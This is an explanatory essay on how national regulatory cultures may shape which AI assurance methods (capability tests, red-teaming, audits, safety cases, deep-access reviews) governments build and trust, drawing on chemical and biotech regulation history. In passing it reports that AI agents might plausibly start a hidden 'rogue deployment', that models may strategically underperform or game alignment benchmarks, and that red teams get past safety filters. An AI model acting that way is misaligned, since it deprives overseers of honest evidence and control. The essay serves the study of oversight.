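# How national regulatory cultures shape which AI assurance methods are built and trusted

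## What AI assurance and regulatory culture mean

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company that develops it, meets stated expectations. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) explains that the term comes from accountancy, which deals with much the same problem. Most people who rely on a company's accounts or its AI model cannot inspect them and need some reason to believe those who can. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves and how its developer manages it. Evaluating means comparing those data with a benchmark, a standard or a rule. Communicating means reporting the result to someone who will act on it, such as a customer or a regulator.

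Governments differ in how they check AI systems. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States test powerful models before release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have fixed safety problems these tests exposed. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on documentation, risk management and a formal check before a high-risk system goes on sale, while China's 2023 measures on generative AI provide for government security assessments and inspections, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) in *Can AI be Auditable?*. One possible explanation is that each country applies to AI the habits it formed while regulating chemicals, drugs or banks. These habits make up its regulatory culture, meaning its lasting ways of framing risks, choosing experts, accepting evidence and settling disputes. There are competing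 explanations, and countries mix methods too much to be classified neatly.

### What an assessor examines, and who the assessor is

An assessor can examine the model or the organisation behind it. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, distinguishes technology-oriented audits, in which the auditor feeds a system inputs and studies the outputs, from process-oriented audits, in which the auditor examines a company's governance and quality management. "Technical assurance" is a good general term for examining the model, and "process assurance" for examining the organisation. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) draws nearly the same distinction, between technology audits and governance audits.

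Researchers can test a public model without asking its maker, but a review of internal procedures depends on the company's cooperation. The review, however, can trace a fault to its source. If a test shows that a hiring system discriminates, a review may find that the cause was unrepresentative training data or careless validation.

Researchers use the word "audit" differently. Mökander applies it to both kinds of examination. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment and somewhat punitive, and uses "assurance" for a constructive examination of processes and outcomes throughout a system's life. When comparing laws or company reports, it is therefore more useful to check what the assessor examined than to rely on the label.

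An AI assessment may be done by the developer, a private firm or nonprofit, or the state. A third-party assessor is anyone outside the developer, including a government body. Developers have the most access to their own systems, but Verma and colleagues note that the public does not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists access to information among the main barriers for private assessors, since companies withhold material to protect commercial confidentiality or security. Both internal and third-party assessors can run tests or review company records such as minutes, so a country's reliance on government oversight does not show which of these its officials do.

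### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of benchmarks. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, so a model can stop being a frontier model even if it hasn't changed.

The most familiar severe risk is that a malicious person with little skill might use a model to develop a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Brundage and colleagues point out that criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems. Developers withhold some details of their biological threat models so that nobody can learn from them. This precaution is sensible, but it means that readers cannot tell from the public documents whether a developer's analysis is good.

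Loss of human control occurs when people become unable to monitor or correct a system, or when the system actively resists them. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's conclusion that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

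The danger of AI-accelerated AI research is that models speed up work on their successors and capabilities outrun the tests and safeguards meant for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from other companies.

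Some of these risks are harder to provide assurance about than others. Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make the structured, standardised claims an auditor could check. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to game it during training. Her objection applies less to tests of cyber attack, where the model either gets into the target system or does not.

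### The main methods

Capability evaluation, the purest form of technical assurance, measures what a model can do. Testers set the model tasks, score its answers or actions, and compare the score with a threshold, an earlier model or human performance. Tasks for frontier models cover areas such as hacking, biology and manipulation, and outside testers may keep their tasks private to make it harder for a developer to train on them. A high score is fairly clear evidence of ability, but a low score is ambiguous because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have strategically underperformed. Any score is harder to interpret if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

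Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is also technical, but it usually tests a system's safeguards. Testers act as attackers, rewording forbidden requests, combining small weaknesses, and trying to get past the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. This resembles penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's computer network with the client's permission. Results depend heavily on the testers' skill, as Brundage and colleagues observe, so a failed attack by a mediocre team is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

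Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against a standard fixed in advance. That standard is what makes it an audit, and the subject can vary. New York City requires an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, which is mainly technical. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own release policy is doing process assurance. The frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues propose combine technical and process assurance. Finance offers both encouragement and warning. It has shown for well over a century that outsiders can review secret material, but it has also produced Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues use those failures to illustrate the danger of auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Mökander cites Michael Power's harsher view that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification"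 whose primary function is to produce comfort.

Management-system certification is entirely a form of process assurance. A certifier checks that a company has the policies, responsibilities and internal controls that a standard prescribes, then issues a certificate. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the UK government classes among standards for process, management and governance. The certificate covers how the company works, not any particular model, so a certified developer can still release a dangerous model. Certifiers and testers can in turn be accredited, which in Britain means that the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether they are competent and impartial. According to the government's roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and certifying assurance processes too early could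 imply a consensus that does not exist.

Conformity assessment is a formal check that a product or management system meets legal requirements or standards, generally before the product reaches the market. Under the EU's AI Act, it applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, medicine and policing. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU member state, carries out the check. Its staff review the technical documentation and risk-management procedures and carry out tests. A system that passes can carry the CE mark. The assessment combines technical and process assurance, in proportions that depend on the law or standard.

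A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in other safety-critical industries used the method before AI developers adopted it. The writer starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones. For an AI model, these might be that it cannot help a novice make a pathogen, that filters would block the attempt anyway, and that staff would notice and withdraw the model if the first two claims proved false. Test results can support the claims about the model and its filters, but the claim about staff needs evidence from inside the organisation, so a safety case involves both kinds of assurance. A reviewer can also reject the argument without running new tests. METR (2026) did roughly this when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. METR concluded that the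 report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions.

In a deep-access review, an outside team works with internal data, staff and documents as well as the model. This too combines technical and process assurance. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access". The company reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety but can let outsiders see it and report their conclusions. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggest how much the depth of access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks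 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive other non-public data. That review agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different sections, so the comparison is only suggestive.

This kind of access comes with conditions. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment of research acceleration and interviewed roughly fifteen employees, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence was redacted, but they must trust METR's account of it.

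Brundage and colleagues sort audits by depth into four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest takes weeks or a few months and relies on ordinary query access to several versions of a model, plus limited internal information. The second takes months at least and adds partial access to the model's internals, governance records and interviews across departments. At the third level, auditors stay for years and may examine any area of concern. At the fourth, they verify continuously and can detect a company that is actively trying to deceive them. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to the second level in length and method, although METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

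### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Halden trains a model that can break into the control systems of power stations. Outside testers build forty mock networks, and the model breaks into thirty-one of them, compared with four for Halden's previous model. A red team then spends two days testing the safeguards and finds a wording that gets the model to carry out an attack for a user with no legitimate reason to request one. The testers' report is correct and alarming, but it contains nothing about how Halden will respond.

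Halden does not respond to its safety team's warnings. Before each of the company's last three launches, the team sent the release committee a written warning. The committee approved all three launches on schedule, and the minutes record no discussion. No test of the model could reveal this problem, because it is in how the company approves releases. A process reviewer could find it using the methods Brundage and colleagues describe: reading release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, then interviewing staff to learn how decisions are made in practice.

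The process reviewer working alone would do no better than the testers did. If nobody at Halden had run the intrusion test, the reviewer could learn from the files that the committee had bad habits, but not that the model can attack a power station. If the committee were diligent and kept excellent minutes, the reviewer might well praise the company without discovering the capability.

Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because a finding can be right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Joining the two examinations helps, as Mökander also argues, but does not remove the problem. Halden might give wider permissions to an internal version of the model that neither team knows about, or relax a filter the week after the testers leave.

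### Five dimensions of regulatory culture

Countries continued to regulate technological hazards differently after their governments began to rely on science, although policy analysts had expected the differences to fade because the science was the same everywhere. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who compares how countries regulate technology, sorts these differences under five headings. Her *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* draws mostly on chemicals, biotechnology and the environment.

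Framing means deciding what the problem is. American regulators of biotechnology focused on the products because they thought genetic modification posed no special hazard in itself. British policymakers remained concerned about the process. Germans saw a political danger as well as a natural one, because the technique seemed to give the state power, and they wanted a law specifically for genetic engineering.

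Regulatory style is the observable part of a regulatory culture, the way officials, companies and citizens deal with each other. In the United States, a private party can sue an agency for building an inadequate technical record. Jasanoff describes such suits as almost unheard of elsewhere, where officials more often settle disputes in private.

Countries also differ in the evidence they accept and the experts they trust. In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies put great effort into estimating the cancer risk from chemicals numerically, while European governments facing comparable hazards preferred to judge the weight of the evidence qualitatively. American advisory panels are supposed to consist of technically competent people with no political allegiance. Many other industrial countries seat government, industry and labour together and trust the panel because it represents the people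 the decision will affect.

The last dimension is the nature of regulatory standards. Since the early 1970s the United States has favoured uniform national standards backed by legal penalties, sometimes criminal. British environmental officials once negotiated standards locally, based on what a particular firm could manage. Jasanoff adds that this British preference later weakened somewhat under European pressure for uniformity, so regulatory cultures can change. She also concedes that political culture is hard to quantify, and that many scholars use it only to explain what other explanations cannot.

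Each of the five has a counterpart in AI. A government must decide whether the danger lies in the model or in the company's conduct, and whether to trust a test score or a documented procedure. It must also choose among machine-learning researchers, accountants and representatives of the public as judges, and between fixed and negotiated thresholds. These choices raise the questions of where a country's preference for one method of assurance comes from and what that method misses when the risk comes from the most capable models.

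## How regulatory culture could shape assurance methods, and the rival explanations

Economic interest is the simplest explanation for why countries regulate the same hazard differently. Jasanoff mentions France, whose heavy reliance on nuclear power may account for its muted anti-nuclear protests. The United States and Britain, which generated acid rain, pursued controls on sulphur less aggressively than Canada and Norway, where it fell. She finds such explanations plausible individually, but objects that researchers use economics for one case, history for the next and litigation for a third, so no general pattern emerges. Economic interest also does not easily explain why governments adopt rules that burden their own industries. Cultural explanations try to account for why a country often responds to quite different threats in similar ways.

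### Three kinds of cultural explanation

Jasanoff sorts these explanations into structural, functional and interpretive ones. A structural explanation starts from how a country divides formal power. An agency that both promotes and regulates a technology, for instance, tends to accept more risk than one that only regulates. Many people think Britain's agriculture ministry underestimated mad cow disease because it was also supposed to help the beef industry. A government institute that tests AI models could face the same conflict if its parent ministry is trying to attract AI companies. Jasanoff objects that structural explanations take institutions as given, so they cannot explain why institutions change or why countries in similar situations differ in their commitments.

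A functional explanation treats risk as a problem that every society must manage to keep its citizens' confidence. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky began the best-known version by combining anthropology with political science. Douglas classified communities by how hierarchical they are and how firmly they separate themselves from outsiders. People in bureaucracies, which score high on both, tend to believe that humans can manage nature through technically grounded rules, a belief that also protects the hierarchy. People in entrepreneurial cultures, which score low on both, tend to believe that nature recovers by itself. By extension, regulators in a bureaucratic culture might require AI systems to be certified before release, while those in an entrepreneurial one might wait for problems to appear. Jasanoff doubts that so few types can describe a large company, let alone a country. She also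 argues that the theory ties people too rigidly to one set of beliefs to explain changes of mind easily, such as German environmentalists' retreat from outright opposition to biotechnology.

Interpretive explanations concern how people make sense of events, including through technical methods that look neutral. Jasanoff's main example is quantitative risk assessment, which American agencies applied to chemicals. Analysts using it usually traced harm to a single substance and located the danger in the inanimate world. They paid little attention to organisations, although sociologists had long observed that people and machines produce accidents together. Capability evaluation may have a similar slant. Officials who think mainly in test scores will look for danger in the model and could easily miss a release committee that ignores its safety team.

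Jasanoff raises no comparable objection to the interpretive approach, which is common in her own field. An obvious weakness of that approach is that someone who already knows what a country did can usually find a national tradition that makes sense of it. Such an explanation is informative only if its supporters say beforehand what the tradition makes unlikely.

### How lawsuits could lead to numbers

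The structural explanation most relevant to AI assurance concerns the courts. American agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and the Freedom of Information Act gives outsiders a strong claim to see their records. A company or campaign group that dislikes a decision can therefore study the reasoning behind it and sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can review whether the decision was "arbitrary or capricious".

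An official who relied on personal judgment is more vulnerable to that charge than one who followed a published method and can reply that anybody with the same data would have reached the same answer. Jasanoff argues that this pressure led American agencies, over time, to use formal techniques such as quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis more than their counterparts elsewhere did. Officials who settle disputes in private have less need to defend their decisions this way.

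Robert Kagan calls the American style "adversarial legalism", meaning policymaking and dispute resolution through formal rules, lawyers and litigation. In the opening chapter of Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters*, he notes that lawsuits are so expensive and frightening that Americans settle most disputes informally. The mechanism still works when trials are infrequent, as long as officials expect one.

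Applied to AI, Jasanoff's argument implies that an American agency with the power to block a model would want to base its decision on whether a test score falls above or below a published threshold. A regulator who negotiates with developers in private could rely more on experts' judgment of their documents. The inference is reasonable but not well tested. Jasanoff describes the link between political structure and formal methods only as a plausible correlation, and the United States differs from Europe in many ways besides its courts.

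The historian Theodore Porter (1995) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on judges. In *Trust in Numbers*, he argues that quantification grows out of pressure from outsiders and matters most where elites are weak, private negotiation is suspect and trust is scarce. This differs from the common view that governments adopted numbers because they had worked so well in science. He explains in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* that experts often dislike the result. Left alone, they would adjust their methods and make exceptions, but sceptical outsiders push them into inflexible rules.

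Porter's argument could apply to a new AI testing body in any country, since such a body would have no reputation to rely on. His theory predicts that distrusted assessors will standardise their work, whether they examine models or companies, so it does not specifically favour testing the model. Porter draws on accounting and insurance as well as laboratories, and an audit against a fixed checklist restricts an expert's discretion much as a benchmark does.

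### Civic epistemology

Officials also need the public to accept their evidence. Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* compares the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. It introduces the term "civic epistemology" for the ways a society tests and accepts knowledge used in public decisions. In her summary in *Civic Epistemologies*, she emphasises what the public expects of the state's experts. Unlike a regulatory style, a civic epistemology therefore cannot exist without public support.

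Jasanoff (2011) writes in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* that Americans expect interested parties to produce competing evidence and attack each other's claims, in the hope that open conflict will expose bias and reveal the truth. Courts and agencies then settle disputes that scientists cannot. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), for example, the Supreme Court found climate science strong enough that the Environmental Protection Agency had to explain why it had not regulated greenhouse gases. Jasanoff (2005) adds in *Judgment Under Siege* that Americans put their trust mainly in bodies of knowledge.

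The British trust individual experts, who earn authority through a record of public service as well as knowledge and must support their claims with observations that ordinary people would accept. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in 2009, a parliamentary committee chose to examine the researchers' conduct rather than their science, and cleared them of wrongdoing. Jasanoff considers this typical of a country where trust depends on whether the state's advisers see and speak honestly for the public.

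Germans trust committees that include every recognised point of view, and legislation often specifies in detail who must sit on them. In 1990, a parliamentary inquiry commission of scientists and politicians endorsed the theory of human-caused climate change, with almost no public conflict over the science. The US National Research Council later criticised the commission because parliament, not scientific bodies, had chosen the experts, although this way of choosing them had made the commission credible in Germany.

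If these habits extend to AI, Americans are likely to trust a test result that rival experts have tried and failed to discredit. The British are likely to trust respected scientists who have examined the system themselves, and Germans a panel that includes developers, unions and consumer groups. All three might still use the same capability evaluation. Civic epistemology gives fairly clear predictions about who should assess a system and who may dispute the findings, but it predicts much less about whether the assessor should examine the model or the company.

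The STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics* describes a seminar at which Jasanoff left open how these national portraits should handle variation within a country, and whether the important differences are between countries or between groups such as companies and social movements. The second question matters for AI because evaluators in London and San Francisco may share more assumptions with each other than with the officials who read their reports.

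*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the theory to advise governments to explain AI rules through forms of public reasoning that their citizens already trust, such as plain-language rulebooks with stable versions and reasons tied to recognised standards. It argues that the public is then far more likely to accept the rules than if the government merely discloses information. Surveys and experiments could test this claim because it concerns trust in assurance, not how governments came to choose their methods.

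### Rivals in politics and the market

Where AI developers are based may matter more than any regulatory tradition. A government that hosts a developer has more ways to obtain the internal records that a process review needs, though one that only imports models can still demand documents as a condition of sale. The host country also loses more when strict rules slow a developer down, much as the countries that produced acid rain had the most to lose from controlling it. If this explanation is right, a country would change its assurance methods after it gained or lost a leading developer.

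State capacity is another practical explanation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that a government's choice of rules should depend partly on what it costs the government to measure results. Governments that employ machine-learning researchers and have enough computing power can test models themselves. Others must pay someone else to test them or rely on what the company writes. Capacity and culture are hard to separate, though, because officials who prefer numbers may hire testers for that reason. It would help to know whether a government began to favor tests before or after it had the staff to run them.

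Industry lobbying could also shape assurance, especially because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Kagan reports that companies' control of technical and financial information is one reason people fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Some studies have documented capture, while others have shown that it is far from inevitable.

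Jasanoff accepts that the oil industry paid for attacks on climate science, but doubts that its money explains why American politicians and voters were so receptive. Multinational companies spread their messages everywhere, yet climate scepticism became more powerful in some countries than in others. A defender of the lobbying explanation could reply that companies concentrate their efforts where they have most at stake. For AI, the best evidence would come from comparing what the same developer requested from several governments with what each government adopted.

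National culture changes too slowly to explain a sudden reversal in policy, but a change of government can. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for risk-management standards, especially for the federal government's own use of AI. President Trump later rescinded it, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) note in *Leashes, not guardrails*.

An earlier dispute suggests how politics and culture can work together. In August 2003, the White House budget office under George W. Bush proposed to supervise outside peer review of the science behind major regulations. The plan would have covered an estimated 200 or more draft documents a year. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical. The office narrowed the plan the following April but kept its central idea. In Jasanoff's account, the proposal moved power from the agencies to the White House, but officials justified it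 in the familiar American language of independent, objective science. A new government may therefore change who controls assurance while defending the change in traditional terms.

One country's regulation can also affect another's, and a research summary by David Lazer at Northeastern University distinguishes several ways this happens. Countries may adopt the same standards to keep access to foreign markets, or learn from another country's experience. They may also make their rules deliberately different to compete for investment. Trade or imitation could therefore explain similar AI laws, and competition could explain different ones, with culture contributing little in either case.

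Kagan discusses the related hypothesis that global competition makes national laws converge. He thinks procedures resist this pressure more than the substance of the law does. Governments might therefore agree to test models for the same dangerous capabilities but still disagree about who may see or challenge the results. Each of the ten case studies in *Regulatory Encounters* follows a multinational company through comparable legal systems in the United States and at least one other country, which holds the business activity roughly constant. This method would suit frontier AI, because a small number of developers deal with several governments.

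### When the technology decides the method

The most developed rival explanation starts from the problem regulators face. Coglianese and Lazer divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing results. Technology-based regulation, which is different from technical assurance, prescribes equipment or actions. Performance-based regulation sets a required result. Management-based regulation requires the company to plan how to control its own risks, without fixing the means or the result.

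They ask whether the government can measure results at a reasonable cost, and whether companies resemble each other and use stable technology:

- If results are easy to measure, the government can require a certain performance.
- If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology.
- If results are hard to measure and companies differ, there is a strong case for regulating their management.

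Food safety illustrates the last situation. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which could not reliably detect microbes. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify hazards throughout production, find the points where those hazards could be controlled, set limits and keep records. Government inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. The United States, which Jasanoff associates with formal risk calculations, thus adopted a form of process assurance when the danger became hard to observe directly.

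This approach later spread around the world. Coglianese and Lazer also mention management-based rules for Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways, and report that these rules seem to have arisen independently. This counts against a strong cultural explanation. So does Kagan's review of earlier research, which reports that regulators' enforcement styles vary between agencies and often depend on features of the task, such as how visible violations are and whether there has been a recent catastrophe.

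However, the theory mainly explains what a sensible government would do. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government wants to achieve its goals at the lowest cost, and real governments may not. They also warn that companies may neglect costly plans unless regulators can make them take public goals seriously. For example, a Massachusetts law required companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to follow the plans.

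Coglianese and Crum conclude that the theory fits AI. AI systems differ in design, training and use, and they change quickly. General-purpose models can also cause too many kinds of harm for an outside regulator to specify or monitor each one. They make an exception for narrow systems, such as an AI-assisted brake, which a regulator can still put through an ordinary brake test. They find management-based elements in the EU's AI Act, which requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, and in Biden's executive order.

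That similarity between Europe and the United States only modestly favours the technological explanation. Coglianese and Crum advocate management-based regulation and discuss just two main examples, the AI Act and the US order, which is no longer in force. Neither is purely management-based, since the AI Act bans some uses outright and guidance issued under the order called for real-world performance tests at least once a year. A management-based rule can even require red-teaming, so its existence does not show that officials prefer documents to tests.

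A good theoretical fit also does not guarantee good results. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which management-based rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge the likely benefits too small or unreliable for such strategies to become the main approach to environmental protection.

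The theory that the technology decides the assurance method is easier to test on individual AI risks. Tests give clearer answers about cyber attack than about loss of control. If the theory is right, governments will therefore rely more on testing for cyber attack and more on process assurance for loss of control, and this difference between risks will be larger than the differences between countries.

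### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: courts and open procedures | Agencies that opponents can sue use published tests and thresholds | Agencies safe from lawsuits use them just as much |
| Porter: distrust of officials | New or distrusted assessors adopt rigid tests or checklists | Highly trusted assessors are equally rigid |
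| Functional: social organisation | Hierarchical countries certify early; entrepreneurial ones wait for problems | One country does both for similar systems |
| Interpretive: civic epistemology | Americans trust contested evidence, the British respected individuals, Germans representative panels | All three publics trust the same assessors for the same reasons |
| Location of developers | Methods change when a country gains or loses a leading developer | Host and importing countries use the same methods |
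| State capacity | Governments test models once they have the staff and computing power | Well-equipped governments still rely on company documents |
| Industry lobbying | Rules follow companies' requests where lobbying is strongest | Governments impose methods that strong lobbies opposed |
| Change of government | Methods change soon after power changes hands | Methods survive several changes of ruling party |
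| Copying | Later rules resemble those of trading partners or early adopters | Similar rules appear without contact or shared markets |
| Nature of the technology | Every country tests measurable risks and reviews processes for the rest | Countries keep their own methods across all risks |

Several explanations can be true at once, and many observations fit more than one. If the US government tests models, for instance, the reason might be fear of lawsuits, the presence of AI developers in the country, or the ease of measuring a particular risk. Changes over time and differences between risks within the same country are more helpful for telling the explanations apart.

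### Two awkward cases

The older research suggests that Americans will favour formal tests and Europeans will favour qualitative judgment. Commitments in Washington involving auditors and boards, and a state testing institute in London, do not obviously fit that pattern.

The structural explanation can partly account for Washington's approach. When a company makes a voluntary commitment, there is no agency decision for a court to review, so officials have less reason to seek defensible numbers. On this view, the preference for numbers should appear when an American agency starts making binding decisions about frontier models. This prediction is useful, but it would be more convincing if someone had made it before the commitments existed.

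Regulatory culture explains Britain's choice of a testing institute more easily, perhaps too easily. Jasanoff describes a British tradition of valuing direct observation by trusted public servants, which fits government scientists testing a model. But the tradition could also have fit a small committee of eminent people reading company documents. If it fits both equally well, the choice of a testing institute is little evidence that the tradition shaped it.

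The older findings are also hard to translate into predictions about AI, because the American preference for numbers concerned how officials weighed evidence, not whether they should examine a product or its manufacturer. A red team can test a model and write a purely qualitative report, and an auditor can reduce a company's procedures to a score. The United States could therefore move from testing models to auditing companies and still prefer numbers. A fairer test would compare how American and British assessors justify their conclusions when they examine the same thing.

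## Case studies from environmental and chemical regulation

Since about 1980, researchers have compared how American and foreign officials deal with the same pollutants, chemicals and factories. Much of the discussion of national regulatory styles goes back to these case studies. The studies covered both how officials worked and how strict the resulting rules were, and the first does not always predict the second.

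### Different procedures, often similar rules

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental regulation in Britain and the United States. According to Cook and Rinfret's *Are they really so different?* (2015), Vogel concluded that the British process was more collaborative, less contentious and freer of political influence, which helped explain why policy and compliance differed between the two countries. American health and safety rules were also often much stricter. Melnick's *Exceptional Regulation* (1986) pointed out that this contradicted the usual picture of Americans as attached to free markets and suspicious of big government.

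In *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Vogel (2003) describes how researchers in the early 1980s compared decisions about where to put terminals for liquefied energy gas. California's criteria would have ruled out the site that the British authorities approved in Scotland. The British criteria would have allowed any of the proposed Californian sites, so the terminal would have gone to the first one suggested, Los Angeles harbour.

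Strict rules do not guarantee clean air, however. Kagan cites Lyle Scruggs's comparison of how quickly rich democracies reduced their main pollutants between 1970 and 1990. The United States made less progress than Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or Sweden, all of which regulated more consensually. The countries differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that consensus works better, but it is a good reason not to judge how well a country protects its environment by the text of its rules.

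*Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen, covers the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. The four countries had similar overall records in controlling suspected carcinogens but used different methods. Jasanoff notes that the European governments did not give carcinogens the same priority as the Americans did or build comparable programmes of testing and risk assessment.

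Individual decisions could still differ sharply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin caused cancer, and the United States banned most uses. British authorities read the same studies, saw no cancer risk and imposed no restrictions. Brickman and his co-authors thought that American companies spent considerably more on the administrative side of compliance, but they did not systematically compare how effective the policies were.

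*Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981), Steven Kelman's study of workplace safety, found an even clearer case of different procedures leading to similarly strict rules. Swedish officials worked out rules in consultation with employers and unions, while American officials held formal hearings and expected lawsuits. American inspectors then enforced the rules with citations and fines, while Swedish inspectors relied mostly on advice and persuasion. Kelman blamed adversarial institutions for keeping opponents apart, because the two sides argue before a third party and "do not talk to each other".

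Richard Wokutch's study of Japanese carmakers, which Kagan also cites, found that Japanese safety inspectors issued far fewer citations and fines than American ones, yet the carmakers' assembly plants in Japan had better safety records than their American plants. Among small manufacturers of parts, the American firms did better. A cooperative style of enforcement may therefore work with large companies that have reputations to protect but fail with smaller ones.

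Wiener (2003) reports in *Whose Precaution After All?* that by the late 1980s, studies comparing countries' regulation had mostly found different procedures but similar strictness. Vogel's comparison with Britain is a partial exception. The main lesson for AI assurance is that two governments can set nearly the same safety requirement and still disagree about what counts as evidence that a company has met it.

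### Putting a number on cancer

The method that most distinguished American agencies was quantitative cancer risk assessment, which estimates how many extra cancers a chemical will cause. An analyst first establishes whether the chemical causes cancer, often by giving large doses to animals, then estimates how the risk falls at the much smaller doses people receive and how much of the chemical they take in.

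In the simplest calculation, the extra lifetime risk of cancer is the substance's potency multiplied by the average daily dose. Suppose a solvent has a potency of 0.02 per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, and people near a factory take in 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram a day. Their extra risk is 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If a million people took in that dose throughout their lives, the analyst would expect ten extra cancers.

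This figure is less certain than it looks. A study of a few hundred rats cannot detect a risk of one in 100,000, so the figure depends on the curve the analyst uses to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. In older models, a single "hit" could start a cancer, while later models included several stages.

American officials favored such numbers partly because of the threat of lawsuits and partly because of a Supreme Court ruling. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the Court held that the federal workplace safety agency could not regulate on conjecture and first had to demonstrate a "significant risk". Wiener credits this decision and a 1983 guidebook from the National Academy of Sciences with spreading scientific risk assessment through American regulation over the next two decades.

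American law did not always require regulators to quantify risk. In the late 1950s Congress barred any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, however small the risk. In 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a federal appeals court accepted precautionary regulation under the Clean Air Act. The preference for quantified risk therefore looks more recent, and more dependent on particular court decisions, than the phrase "national culture" suggests. This favours the structural explanation, in which courts shape methods, over the idea that Americans have a lasting preference for measurement.

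Jasanoff criticises the technique for directing attention to some causes of harm and away from others. Analysts usually assessed one substance at a time, and rarely accounted for exposure to a substance by several routes or for substances that do more harm together than separately. They also played down behaviour. A standard assessment of asbestos, for instance, might disregard which workers smoked, even though smoking greatly increases the danger. Until environmental justice campaigners applied pressure, analysts did not normally consider that poor and minority communities often live near many sources of pollution.

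Research also neglected organisational causes. Jasanoff adds that the method shaped government funding, which went more to questions that interested mathematical modellers than to those that interested social scientists. By 1996 the National Research Council had recommended that agencies combine technical analysis more closely with public deliberation.

Most of these omissions have a counterpart in tests of AI models. An evaluation of a single model may miss what several models can do together, or what a skilled user can do with one. Evaluators can design tests for both, but not for the organisational causes.

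### Genetic engineering as product, process or programme

Biotechnology regulation shows most clearly how a country's definition of a problem can determine what assessors examine. American and British policymakers both worried at first about the process of genetic modification, but a consensus then formed across the American government to regulate mainly the products. On that view, there is no reason to treat a modified tomato differently from any other tomato with the same properties. British policymakers continued to think the process was too poorly understood to be declared safe, which is a reason to examine its use whatever the product.

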